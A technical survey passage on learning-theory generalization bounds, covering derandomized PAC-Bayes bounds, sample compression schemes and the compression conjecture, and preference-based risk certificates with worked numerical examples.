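Users normally want one fixed model that gives the same answer each time, but R(Q) is an average over many models, and the fixed model can be worse than that average. A simple guarantee covers the majority vote, which gives the label that most of Q's weight supports. If the vote is wrong, models with at least half of the weight are wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R(Q). For the first network of Dziugaite and Roy, this doubles the bound from 16.1% to 32.2%, although in experiments voting usually lowers the error. For the fully connected MNIST network with a random prior centre, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured test errors of 9.2% for the random network, 5.7% for a vote of 100 draws and 5.6% for the network with the mean weights. The 31.6% certificate covers only the random network.

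Shrinking the noise until every draw behaves like the mean would transfer the certificate to the mean weights, but it increases the KL divergence in the bound. If the Gaussian prior and posterior share a standard deviation s, this divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², so dividing s by 10 multiplies it by 100. Dziugaite and colleagues report that most attempts to get non-vacuous bounds for ordinarily trained networks fail at this step.

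If the risk, measured with a smooth loss, has curvature of at most c in every direction, then the risk of the mean weights exceeds R(Q) by at most c/2 times the total variance of the noise. For a million weights with s = 0.05, the total variance is 2,500, so c would have to be below 0.00004 to keep the extra term under 5 points. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses smoothness to turn a bound on R(Q) into a bound for a single fixed model. It also covers losses with no common upper limit, such as the squared loss, by assuming that each model's own loss is bounded.

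A cheaper option is to draw one model from Q and keep it. Catoni, Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, and more recently Paul Viallard and colleagues have proved bounds for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N.

The proof needs no change of measure. The mean of exp(N kl(r(h)‖R(h))) P(h)/Q(h) under Q is at most the mean of exp(N kl(r(h)‖R(h))) under P. The average of that over samples is at most 2√N, and Markov's inequality gives the result. For Gaussians with a common standard deviation, ln(Q(h)/P(h)) varies around the KL with a standard deviation of √(2 KL), which is 100 for a KL of 5,000. The complexity term for a single drawn model is therefore almost the same as for the average over Q. However, the user has to keep the first draw or take a union bound over several. The drawn network also still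 has noise in its weights, so it is usually less accurate than the network with the mean weights.

For a deterministic learning algorithm, Q is a single point, and its KL divergence from a continuous prior is infinite. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, get finite divergences by dividing the sample into blocks and conditioning the distribution of the learned model on one block at a time. In their example, an algorithm estimates the mean of a Gaussian by averaging N values. Conditioned on only one value, the estimate is still uncertain because the other values are unknown. If the prior is centred on the true mean with variance 1/N, the divergences for all N single-value blocks add up to about half a nat.

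Frey and colleagues' bound limits the gap between risk and training error on average over samples, and evaluating it requires some knowledge of the data distribution. They also prove that, in general, no comparable bound can hold with high probability, shrink at a reasonable rate as N grows and depend only logarithmically on δ, all at the same time. Their bound therefore cannot certify one particular trained model.

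## Sample compression: models rebuilt from a few training examples

Sample compression bounds measure a model's complexity by the information needed to pick out the training examples that rebuild it. This works for thresholds on the whole numbers, where the PAC-Bayes theorem can't guarantee a useful bound because no prior fixed in advance is close to all of them. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every number at or above the smallest training example labelled "yes". It makes no training errors on any data that some threshold fits, and it can be rebuilt from that one example. Picking one example out of N takes ln N nats, which is 6.9 for N = 1,000, however large the numbers are.

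### Compression and reconstruction

*Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) describes a scheme with two functions. The compression function selects a few of the N training examples, called the compression set. The reconstruction function turns any such set into a model. In the basic scheme, the rebuilt model must label all N training examples correctly, including the discarded ones. The scheme recovers only the labels of the discarded examples, not the examples themselves.

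The compression function may use all the data, but the reconstruction function must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. If training uses random numbers, their seed must be fixed beforehand too.

Some models cannot be rebuilt from the chosen examples alone, so Littlestone and Warmuth also allow a message from a finite list. For instance, 4n boundary points are enough to rebuild a union of n rectangles if the message records which points belong to which rectangle.

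**An interval on a line.** The model answers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. The compression function keeps the leftmost and rightmost "yes" examples, and the reconstruction function returns the smallest interval that contains both. This interval contains every "yes" example, and it excludes every "no" example because it lies within the true interval. *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Floyd and Warmuth, 1995) does the same for rectangles with four examples and for unions of n intervals with 2n.

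A **support vector machine** separates examples with two labels by the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. The examples that touch the edges of the gap are the support vectors. The others have no effect on the hyperplane, so the training algorithm is its own reconstruction function: running it again on the support vectors alone gives the same result. If the data are separable and have n features, at most n + 1 examples are needed to reconstruct the hyperplane.

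The perceptron, a learning rule from 1958, starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples in turn. When it misclassifies an example, it adds the input to the weights if the correct label is "yes" and subtracts it if the label is "no". It changes nothing otherwise, so the examples that caused updates, in the right order, are enough to replay the training. If all inputs have length at most 1 and some hyperplane through the origin separates the labels with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² updates, regardless of the number of features. Floyd and Warmuth prove more generally that any learner that sees examples one at a time and changes only after mistakes yields a compression scheme no larger than its maximum number of mistakes.

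### The bound

Suppose the compression set has k examples and the rebuilt model makes no errors on the other N − k. The compression function chose the k examples using the full training set, so the other N − k are not a held-out test set.

The proof therefore starts with a subset fixed in advance, such as examples 1 to k. The model rebuilt from these depends on nothing else, so the remaining examples really are a test set for it. If its risk is above ε, the probability that it labels all of them correctly is below (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) possible subsets, and a union bound over them gives

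P(the rebuilt model has risk above ε) < C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N−k).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the certificate

R ≤ 1 − exp(−(ln C(N, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (N − k)).

A message chosen from Q possibilities adds ln Q to the numerator. If the compression set is empty and the message describes the whole model, the bound is the Occam bound.

For N = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, ln C(N, k) is 53.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is 5.6%. This assumes the user fixed the size of the compression set beforehand. If training determines the size, the user can divide δ equally among the 1,000 sizes from 0 to 999, which adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 to the numerator and raises the bound to 6.2%.

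Counting subsets accounts for 53.9 of the 63.8 nats, or 84%. If someone had picked the ten examples without looking at the other 990, the ordinary held-out bound of 0.30% would apply. Each of the ten examples adds about 5.4 nats, as much as about 8 bits in a description of the model, whether the example is a single number or a large photograph.

| Examples in the compression set | Nats from counting subsets | Bound on the risk |
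|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 13.1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 53.9 | 6.2% |
| 50 | 195.7 | 19.5% |
| 100 | 321.9 | 30.8% |
| 200 | 496.9 | 46.9% |

The first row covers the threshold classifier. The PAC-Bayes bound for 64-bit thresholds was 5.0% at the same sample size. A support vector machine on 10 features can be rebuilt from at most 11 training examples, which gives a bound of 6.7%, compared with 27% from the VC bound.

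For the perceptron, the message must record the order of the updates and any repeats. With γ = 0.25 there can be 16 updates, and 1,000 examples allow 1,000¹⁶ sequences of that length. The natural logarithm of this number is 110.5, compared with 79.7 for the number of unordered sets of 16. The resulting bound is 11.5%. It would be 8.7% if the order did not matter.

These bounds can still be several times too high. The risk of the interval rule exceeds 0.5% in only about 4% of draws, but its bound is 2.3%, or 1.6% if the number of examples kept is fixed at two. The union bound covers all 499,500 pairs of examples, although the rule can only choose the outermost "yes" examples. Removing any other example leaves the choice unchanged. This property, called preference, allows much sharper bounds.

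### Models with training errors

On noisy data, a model rebuilt from a few examples usually misclassifies some of the others. Let c be the size of the compression set and e the number of errors on the other examples. Littlestone and Warmuth add the e misclassified examples to the compression set, and a message marks the ones that the reconstruction function should ignore. The model makes no errors outside this larger set, whose size k = c + e is called the complexity of the model.

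With N = 1,000, c = 10 and e = 10, there are C(1000, 20) × C(20, 10) combinations of set and message. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of size and error count gives a risk bound of 11.9%.

Inverting the binomial tail gives a tighter bound. For a subset fixed in advance, the number of errors on the other N − c examples follows the binomial distribution, as in a held-out test. The certificate is the held-out bound for e errors in N − c examples, with δ replaced by the share assigned to that subset and size. In the same example, the certificate is 9.1%. François Laviolette, Mario Marchand and Mohak Shah published this version in 2005, and Thore Graepel, Ralf Herbrich and John Shawe-Taylor derived PAC-Bayesian compression bounds the same year.

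### Real-valued losses

The binomial tail applies only when each prediction is either right or wrong. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, extend the bound to other losses by borrowing from PAC-Bayes proofs. They measure the gap between the average loss r on the examples outside the compression set and the expected loss R on new data with a comparator Δ(r, R), which the user chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every compression set and message at once,

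Δ(r, R) ≤ (ln C(N, c) + ln(1/w) + ln(E/δ)) / (N − c).

Here w is a weight that the user assigns to the size c and the message before seeing the data. For the size, Bazinet and colleagues use (6/π²)/(c + 1)², which gives small sets more weight and adds up to 1 over all sizes. E is the mean of exp((N − c) Δ(r, R)) over random samples, for one fixed subset and message.

The proof starts with a fixed subset and message, for which exp((N − c) Δ(r, R)) exceeds E/δ′ with probability at most δ′ by Markov's inequality. Setting δ′ = δw/C(N, c) and taking a union bound over all subsets and messages gives the theorem without a change of measure.

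The comparator determines which losses the theorem covers. For losses between 0 and 1, the divergence kl(r‖R) gives E ≤ 2√(N − c). In the example with ten errors, this yields 9.8%, slightly above the 9.1% from the binomial tail. For losses without an upper limit, Bazinet and colleagues use λ(R − r), with λ > 0 fixed in advance, and assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from its mean are about as rare as for a Gaussian variable with some standard deviation ς. The bound is then

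R ≤ r + λς²/2 + (ln C(N, c) + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / (λ(N − c)).

#### Experiments

To get networks with small compression sets, Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that trains on a small set and repeatedly adds the example with the largest loss. The table shows averages over five runs, with δ = 0.01:

| Task | Share of the data in the compression set | Training error | Test error | Certificate (kl) |
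|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 8, convolutional network | 0.87% | 0% | 0.25% | 5.1% |
| Telling 4 from 9, convolutional network | 2.23% | 0% | 0.77% | 10.5% |
| Telling 4 from 9, stopped early | 1.26% | 0.51% | 1.13% | 8.6% |
| Positive or negative product review, DistilBERT | 0.79% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 13.9% |

The third row comes from stopping before the training error reaches zero. The bound holds for all subsets at once, so the user can compute a certificate at every step and keep the model with the lowest certificate. Here, choosing the model this way lowered the certificate but raised the test error.

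Bazinet and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, in the ordinary way on half of their reviews. They then ran Pick-to-Learn on the other half and computed the bound from that half only. The partly trained network is part of the reconstruction function, so its size does not affect the bound. Ordinary training on the data gave a test error of 4.2%.

The exact binomial bound is never higher than the kl bound. Bazinet and colleagues report a much lower kl certificate than binomial certificate when there are training errors, 13.9% against 21.9% for DistilBERT, but they approximated the binomial bound because they found the exact inversion numerically unstable.

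On all ten digits, Bazinet and colleagues compared certificates for the cross-entropy loss, capped at 11.5. Pick-to-Learn got 0.83, and a PAC-Bayes network trained by the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got 0.011. The two figures are probably on different scales. The PAC-Bayes network's reported test loss is 0.0045, about a tenth of the ordinary network's 0.050, but if 0.0045 is a fraction of the cap, the loss is about 0.052 and the two networks nearly agree. On a common scale, the PAC-Bayes certificate would be about 0.13, or roughly a sixth of Pick-to-Learn's instead of a seventieth. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the gap to the training methods, since PAC-Bayes training minimises the bound directly, while Pick-to-Learn has little control over the balance between errors and the size of the compression set.

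The paper also computes risk bounds for forests of regression trees, which predict a number, on five small data sets. On the power plant data, the forest used 0.5% of the examples. Its test error was 6.3 and the bound was 13.7, with the largest possible error assumed to be 90.6. The forests' test errors were 1.3 to 3.5 times those of forests trained on all the data, though the paper calls its forests competitive.

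### Learned reconstruction functions

In the examples so far, the reconstruction function is either the training algorithm itself or a hand-designed rule. Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) instead train a neural network as the reconstruction function in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*. This network is a hypernetwork, meaning that it outputs the weights of another, smaller network.

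In their system, a compressor picks a fixed number c of examples from the data set, and an optional second network writes a message of b bits. A reconstructor then reads the examples and any message and outputs the weights of the final classifier.

The reconstructor has to be independent of the sample used in the bound, so Leblanc and colleagues train all three parts on other, related tasks. For a new task with N examples, the compressor and the reconstructor run without further training, and the certificate is the binomial bound with δ divided by C(N, c) × 2ᵇ. With N = 2,000, c = 3 examples, b = 64 bits, δ = 0.05 and no errors, the risk bound is 3.4%. The 64 bits add 44 nats to ln(1/δ), and the three examples add 21.

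In a toy problem, the system had to separate two interleaved half-moons of points, which were rotated, moved and rescaled for each task. After training on 300 tasks, it could do so almost perfectly on a new one from three examples.

The results on images show that the method is useful only when there is something to learn from the new data. In one experiment, each task was to recognise digits after a few hundred pixels had swapped places. The certificates were lower than those of earlier PAC-Bayes methods, but the classifiers were no more accurate than a control that ignored the new data and always output the same network. The tasks were so similar that the sample taught the method nothing, and an ordinary held-out test is enough to certify a fixed network.

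In the other experiment, each task was to tell one randomly chosen class from another, with handwritten digits or photographs. The control performed close to guessing, so the system had to use the sample to do well. Most versions had test errors competitive with those of the earlier methods and, unlike the earlier methods, gave informative certificates. The bound does not grow when the classifier differs greatly between tasks, as long as a few examples and a short message are enough to specify it.

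Leblanc and colleagues also tried a message of real numbers with Gaussian noise added. The bound then includes a KL divergence for the message and the number of possible subsets for the examples, and it applies to the risk averaged over the noise.

### Compression and the VC dimension

A compression scheme of fixed size guarantees that a class is learnable. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class with finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth asked whether a size of at most a constant times d is always enough, which became known as the sample compression conjecture. If it is true, compression gives every such class a guarantee close to the VC bound.

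Compression size and VC dimension d are equal in many cases. Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size d for every maximum class, one that reaches the limit in Sauer's lemma on every finite set of inputs. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) gives a scheme of size 1 for every class with d = 1. The size can also be smaller than d. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but Littlestone and Warmuth cite an algorithm that needs only two examples.

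For general classes, early schemes used boosting, which trains a series of weak models, each on a few examples chosen to correct the previous models' mistakes, and combines them by vote. The vote fits the whole sample of N examples after about log N rounds, so the number of examples kept is on the order of d log N and still grows with the sample.

In *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on N. They consider a game in which one player picks a training example and the other picks a model learned from a few examples. The minimax theorem provides a distribution over these models such that, for each training example, a model drawn from the distribution is right with high probability. They then draw a short list of models from this distribution whose majority vote is right on every training example. The length of the list depends on the dual VC dimension,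 which is the VC dimension after swapping the roles of inputs and models. The dual VC dimension can be exponential in d, so the size of their scheme is 2 to the power of a constant times d.

Another route, suggested by Floyd and Warmuth, was to enlarge a class to a maximum class of slightly higher VC dimension and use the maximum class's compression scheme. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2024) ruled this out. Enlarging a class never lowers its dual VC dimension, and the dual VC dimension of a maximum class is at most about twice its VC dimension. A class whose dual VC dimension is exponential in its VC dimension therefore fits only into maximum classes of exponentially large VC dimension.

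#### A nearly quadratic scheme

In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that a size of order d² log² d is enough for every VC class, with a message of order d log² d bits. Cogentic, an AI system that runs on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without hints for about $344. Its first scheme had a size of roughly d¹⁶, which it reduced in several steps. The human authors then simplified the proof.

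The rebuilt model is a weighted vote of models from the class. An order of all the models is fixed before seeing the data. The compression function then chooses s training inputs, without labels, that split the class into groups of models that label those inputs identically. The reconstruction function takes the first model in each group as a candidate for the vote. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (s + 1)ᵈ groups.

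About d log d labelled examples then set the weights. All candidates start with equal weight, and each labelled example reduces the weight of those that get it wrong. The vote uses the average of the weights over these steps. The vote fits the whole sample if some weighting of the candidates puts at most a quarter of the weight on wrong answers for every training example.

Most of the proof shows how to choose inputs that guarantee such a weighting. The inputs are chosen in batches, and each batch either makes the chosen inputs sufficient or raises the entropy of the weights on the groups by a fixed amount. The entropy is at most d log₂(s + 1), so the process ends after about d log d batches.

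This settles a weaker form of the conjecture that asked for a size polynomial in d. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, notes that the linear form is still open. Some classes need at least d examples, and no class with two labels is known to need more than d labelled examples. Chernikov's own scheme always returns a model from the original class, while a majority vote may not, but its size is exponential in d. With infinitely many possible labels, learnability does not guarantee a scheme of bounded size, because Chirag Pabbaraju found a learnable class that has none.

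The general schemes are far too large for numerical certificates. For d = 1, the constants in the proof by Cai and colleagues give an upper limit of more than two billion unlabelled inputs, although a single example is enough for any class with d = 1.

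## Sharper bounds when discarded examples do not affect the selection

The union bound over subsets allows for many selections that a rule would never make. The interval rule, for instance, keeps only the two outermost "yes" examples. Most of this allowance is unnecessary when discarded examples do not affect the selection.

### Preference

Let S(U) be the compression set that a rule selects from a data set U. The rule has the preference property if it also selects S(U) from every subset of U that contains S(U). Under this property, removing any or all of the discarded examples does not change the selection.

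The interval rule has this property, because removing any "no" example, or any "yes" example between the two outermost "yes" examples, leaves those two in place. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) gives another example, a rule that goes through the points in order and keeps each one that is more than a distance γ from every point already kept. Removing a skipped point does not change any later decision.

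A rule that keeps the median lacks the property. From the numbers 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 it selects 5. Without 8 and 9, which it had discarded, it selects 4.

Older papers call the property stability. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, renamed it preference because "stability" suggests that nothing changes, or that small changes in the data have small effects. The new name fits an equivalent definition, in which a rule that does not select an available subset still does not select it after one more example is added.

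### From an average to a guarantee

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this property in their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition* to bound the average risk of a support vector machine. Their argument works for any rule that has preference, selects at most k examples and produces a model with no training errors. They draw N + 1 examples, leave one out at random and train on the other N. If the rule would not select the left-out example from all N + 1, then leaving it out changes neither the selection nor the model, so the model labels that example correctly. The model can therefore mislabel the left-out example only if it is one of the at most k selected examples, which has probability at most k/(N + 1).

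With k = 10 and N = 1,000, the average risk is at most 1.0%. But a certificate has to hold for almost every sample, and for that Markov's inequality gives only a loose bound of 20% at δ = 0.05. Chervonenkis later wrote that the result on the average dated from 1966. A sharp version that holds with high probability remained an open problem until 2020. Zhivotovskiy (2017) made partial progress in *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression*, with a bound of order k ln(1/δ)/N.

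Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) solved the problem with a short proof in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. Before looking at the data, they divide the N examples into 2k blocks and list every way of choosing half of the blocks. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 20 blocks of 50 examples and 184,756 halves. The ten selected examples lie in at most ten blocks, so at least one half contains them all. By the preference property, training on this half alone gives the same model as training on everything. The other 500 examples are a test set for that model, and it makes no errors on them.

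Nobody knows in advance which half will contain the selected examples, so a union bound has to cover all of them. There are fewer than 4ᵏ halves, which gives

R < 2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (N − 2k).

In the example this is 3.4%, compared with 5.6% from the union bound over all 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten examples. Each selected example now adds 1.4 nats instead of 5.4, but only half the data serve as a test set.

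The number of examples needed for a given risk does not include the logarithmic factor in the older bounds. For support vector machines on separable data, it matches the known lower bound up to a constant. If discarded examples can affect the selection, the logarithmic factor cannot be removed in general, because Floyd and Warmuth found compression schemes that need it.

Hanneke and Kontorovich extended the result in two directions. If training determines the size of the compression set, they give size k a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These shares add up to δ over all sizes, and the bound in the example becomes 4.4%, compared with 6.2% without preference. They also covered models with training errors, for which the risk differs from the training error by at most

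√(4(k ln 4 + ln(4(k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)) / (N − 2k)),

where k counts only the selected examples. The constants are large. For ten selected examples and ten errors among the other 990, the certificate is about 32%, although the binomial bound of the last section gave 9.1% without using preference at all.

### Change of compression

Campi and Garatti first set the model aside and study the selection alone. The probability of change of compression, φ, is the probability that adding one new example z to the compression set changes the selection:

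φ = P(S(S(D) ∪ {z}) ≠ S(D)), for a fixed data set D.

The new example is added to the compression set S(D), not to the full data set. For the interval rule, φ is the probability that a new "yes" example falls outside the current interval, which equals the model's risk.

If a model makes training errors, φ can be smaller than the risk, because the model may misclassify a new example that would not change the selection. Counting the misclassified training examples as part of the selection, as in the last section, fixes this. The size of the selection is then the complexity k.

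The larger selection still has preference. If a subset of the original data contains the larger selection, the original rule selects the same examples from it as from the full data, so the model is the same. The errors are also the same, because the subset contains every example on which the model errs.

The probability of change φ for the larger selection is an upper bound on the risk, because the selection changes whenever the model errs on a new example z. Suppose that adding z leaves the selection unchanged. Then the rule has discarded z, and the model rebuilt from the selection is also unchanged. Since the rule keeps every example on which the model errs, the model must be right about z. Any upper bound on φ is therefore also an upper bound on the risk, whether or not the model makes training errors.

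### The bound

For k from 0 to N − 1, let ε(k) be the solution between 0 and 1 of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (δ/N) Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over m from k to N − 1,

and let ε(N) = 1. Campi and Garatti proved that if the selection has preference, then φ ≤ ε(k) with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the size of the selection. The bound makes no assumption about the distribution of the data and needs no limit on k in advance.

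There is an easier form for calculation. If we multiply both sides by εᵏ⁺¹, the terms become probabilities for a coin that lands on "error" with probability ε. The equation then reads

Nε × P(exactly k errors in N tosses) = δ × P(more than k errors in N tosses).

With N = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the two sides are about equal at ε = 2.17%. The probability of exactly ten errors is then 0.0023, and multiplying it by Nε = 21.7 gives about 0.05 on the left. The right side is also about 0.05, because more than ten errors are almost certain at this error rate. The bound is therefore 2.2%, compared with 1.7% for a held-out test with ten errors in 1,000 fresh examples.

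The table compares the bounds at N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. In the column without preference, the rebuilt model makes no errors outside the compression set.

| Complexity k | Without preference | Hanneke and Kontorovich, no training errors | Campi and Garatti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 19.5% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 37.7% | 13.2% |
| 200 | 46.9% | 97.0% | 24.2% |

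The halving argument gives a higher bound than the plain union bound when the compression set is large, because it divides by N − 2k. Campi and Garatti's bound is the lowest in every row, and it is never below k/N. Increasing N and k tenfold from the second row, to 10,000 and 100, lowers the bound from 2.2% to 1.3%. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the second-row bound only to 3.8%.

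With ten selected examples and ten errors on the others, k = 20 and the bound is 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the binomial bound without preference. A support vector machine that separates the data on 10 features has a complexity of at most 11, which gives a bound of 2.3%, compared with 6.7% without preference.

A user can also fix the certificate before seeing the data. The Guaranteed Error Machine, a classifier that Campi introduced in 2010, starts from one extra labelled example and grows a ball around it until the ball touches a training example with the other label. Every input inside the ball gets the centre's label. The touched example becomes the next centre, and the procedure repeats up to d times. The classifier abstains on inputs outside the balls. This selection has preference and contains at most d examples. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, the probability of a wrong label is therefore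 at most 2.2%, whatever the data look like. The bound does not limit how often the classifier abstains.

### Proof by counting

Campi and Garatti's original proof requires solving an optimisation problem over infinitely many variables. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) replaced that proof with an elementary counting argument in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*.

Assume for now that no two examples are identical. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the rule, given only the first m examples, selects exactly the first k of them and φ exceeds ε(k), where ε(k) is always computed for the full N. These probabilities form a triangular array with rows m = 0, …, N and, in row m, columns k = 0, …, m.

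The bound fails if φ exceeds ε(k) when the rule sees all N examples. The examples are i.i.d., so every set of k examples is as likely to be the selection as the first k. There are C(N, k) such sets, so

P(the bound fails) = Σ C(N, k) p(k, N), summed over k from 0 to N − 1.

The term for k = N is zero because ε(N) = 1 and no probability exceeds 1. Two relations, one along the rows of the array and one down its columns, are enough to show that the sum is at most δ.

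The row relation is that, for every m,

Σ C(m, k) p(k, m) ≤ 1, summed over k from 0 to m.

By the same symmetry, the left side is the probability that φ exceeds ε(k) when the rule is applied to m examples, so it is at most 1.

The column relation is

p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) p(k, m).

To see why, suppose the rule selects the first k examples from the first m + 1. By preference, it also selects them from the first m, and φ is the same in both cases because it depends only on the selected examples. Preference also implies that adding example m + 1 to the k selected examples alone would leave the selection unchanged. This has probability 1 − φ, which is below 1 − ε(k) whenever φ exceeds ε(k).

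Applying the column relation N − m times gives p(k, N) ≤ (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵐ p(k, m) for every m from k to N − 1. Each of these inequalities limits the same quantity, so any weighted average of them does too. Choose the weights w(k, m) so that

C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵐ w(k, m) = (δ/N) C(m, k).

For each k the weights have to add up to 1 over m, and this requirement is exactly the equation that defines ε(k). Substituting the weighted average into the failure probability gives

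P(the bound fails) ≤ Σ (δ/N) Σ C(m, k) p(k, m),

where the outer sum runs over the rows m from 0 to N − 1 and the inner sum over k. By the row relation each inner sum is at most 1. There are N rows, so the total is at most δ.

If some examples can be identical, the proof makes them distinct by tagging each example with an independent random number. The rule then chooses between otherwise identical examples by taking those with the lowest tags. This tagged rule still has preference, and its probability of change is at least that of the original rule.

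### Bounds from below

The risk can be low even when the selection is large. Campi and Garatti describe an extreme case in which every example is the same and the rule keeps at most 100 copies. With N ≥ 100, the complexity is 100, but a new copy never changes the selection, so φ is zero. Preference alone therefore gives no lower bound.

Campi and Garatti prove a lower bound on the probability that a new example changes the selection, under two further conditions. No single value may have a positive probability of occurring, which rules out the example with copies. The rule must also be non-associative, which means that if several new examples each leave the selection unchanged on their own, they leave it unchanged together. The result is also a lower bound on the risk if the selection changes only when the model errs on the new example.

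The two limits are the solutions α of one equation:

(δ/2N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)](1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᴺ + (δ/6N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)](1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1.

The left sum runs over m from k to N − 1, as before, and the right sum runs over m from N + 1 to 4N, which represents hypothetical further examples. For k below N, one solution lies below k/N and the other above it. A negative lower solution counts as zero. With N = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the risk lies between 0.34% and 2.3%. The upper limit is slightly higher than the one-sided 2.2% because the failure probability now covers both sides.

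Convex hulls meet all the conditions if the points come from a continuous distribution. The hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. Treated as a model, the hull errs on a new point that falls outside it. The selected examples are the corners of the hull. The other points lie within it, so removing them changes neither the hull nor the selection.

Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points in three dimensions, computed their hull, and compared its number of corners with its risk. They repeated this many times, with Gaussian points and with points spread evenly in a cube. The two distributions gave quite different clouds of results, but both clouds lay within the limits for δ = 0.001 and filled most of the gap between those limits. The limits therefore leave little room for improvement in this case.

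The conditions also hold for support vector regression, as long as the labels vary continuously. This method predicts a number, and a prediction counts as an error if it is off by more than a set tolerance. For support vector machines that classify, only the upper bound applies, because a new example can change the selection even when the model classifies it correctly.

### Why the upper bound cannot improve everywhere

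Paccagnan and Tirlea also showed that the 2023 bound is tight. They constructed a family of selection rules that have the preference property and for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ.

The data are numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The rule sorts them in increasing order and keeps the j-th smallest if it is at most ε(j − 1) + η, where η is a tiny positive number. It stops at the first number that fails this test. Preference holds because the numbers after the stopping point do not affect which numbers the rule keeps.

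Suppose the rule stops early, keeping k < N numbers. A new number changes the selection exactly when it is at most ε(k) + η, so φ equals ε(k) + η, which is just above the bound. The bound therefore fails whenever the rule stops early. As η shrinks to zero, the row and column relations both become equalities, and the probability of stopping early tends to δ.

In a simulation with N = 10, δ = 0.05 and a billion data sets, the failure rate approached 5% from below as η shrank. In about 95% of the data sets, the rule kept all ten numbers and the bound was 100%.

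No practical learning algorithm behaves like this, so the theorem does not show that the bound is tight for a particular algorithm. For example, the interval rule's risk rarely exceeds 0.5%, while its bound is 0.9%. A tighter bound for such a rule has to use other properties of the rule besides preference.

### A margin that shrinks like 1/√N

The error in estimating the probability of a fixed event by its frequency in N trials shrinks like 1/√N. The 2023 bound exceeds k/N by a margin that can shrink only like √(ln N/N), which is slightly slower. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) asked whether the logarithm is unavoidable when the same data are used both to build the model and to bound its risk.

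No valid bound that depends only on k can be below k/N if δ is under one half. The proof uses N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and an integer q. The model is an interval that ends at 1 and never starts below q/N. It errs on numbers outside the interval, so its risk is at least q/N. If fewer than q numbers lie below q/N, the interval starts at the q-th smallest number and the rule selects the q smallest ones. Otherwise, the interval starts at q/N and the rule selects all the numbers below q/N. The complexity k is therefore exactly q whenever at most q numbers fall below q/N, which happens with probability at least one half. A bound below k/N would be false in those draws, so it would fail more often than δ allows.

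For the margin, Garatti and Campi return to the choice of weights in the proof. Nothing requires the failure probability to be split equally over the N rows of the array. They put all of δ on one row, M = N − ⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. The defining equation then has an explicit solution,

ε(k) = 1 − (δ C(M, k)/C(N, k))^(1/(N − M)) for k ≤ M,

and ε(k) = 1 for larger k. This is never above k/N by more than 1/√N or 2 ln(1/δ)/√N, whichever is larger. The logarithm of N has gone, so learning from the data does not slow down the rate at which we can estimate the risk.

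With N = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, M is 969 and the bound is 10.1%, far above the 2.2% from equal weights. The reason is easiest to see at k = 0, where the formula gives 1 − δ^(1/31) = 9.2%. This is the held-out bound for 31 test examples with no errors, so the other 969 examples do not tighten the bound.

| Complexity k, with N = 1,000 | Equal weights (2023) | One row (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 10.1% |
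| 100 | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| 200 | 24.2% | 27.6% |
| 500 | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 700 | 74.9% | 73.7% |

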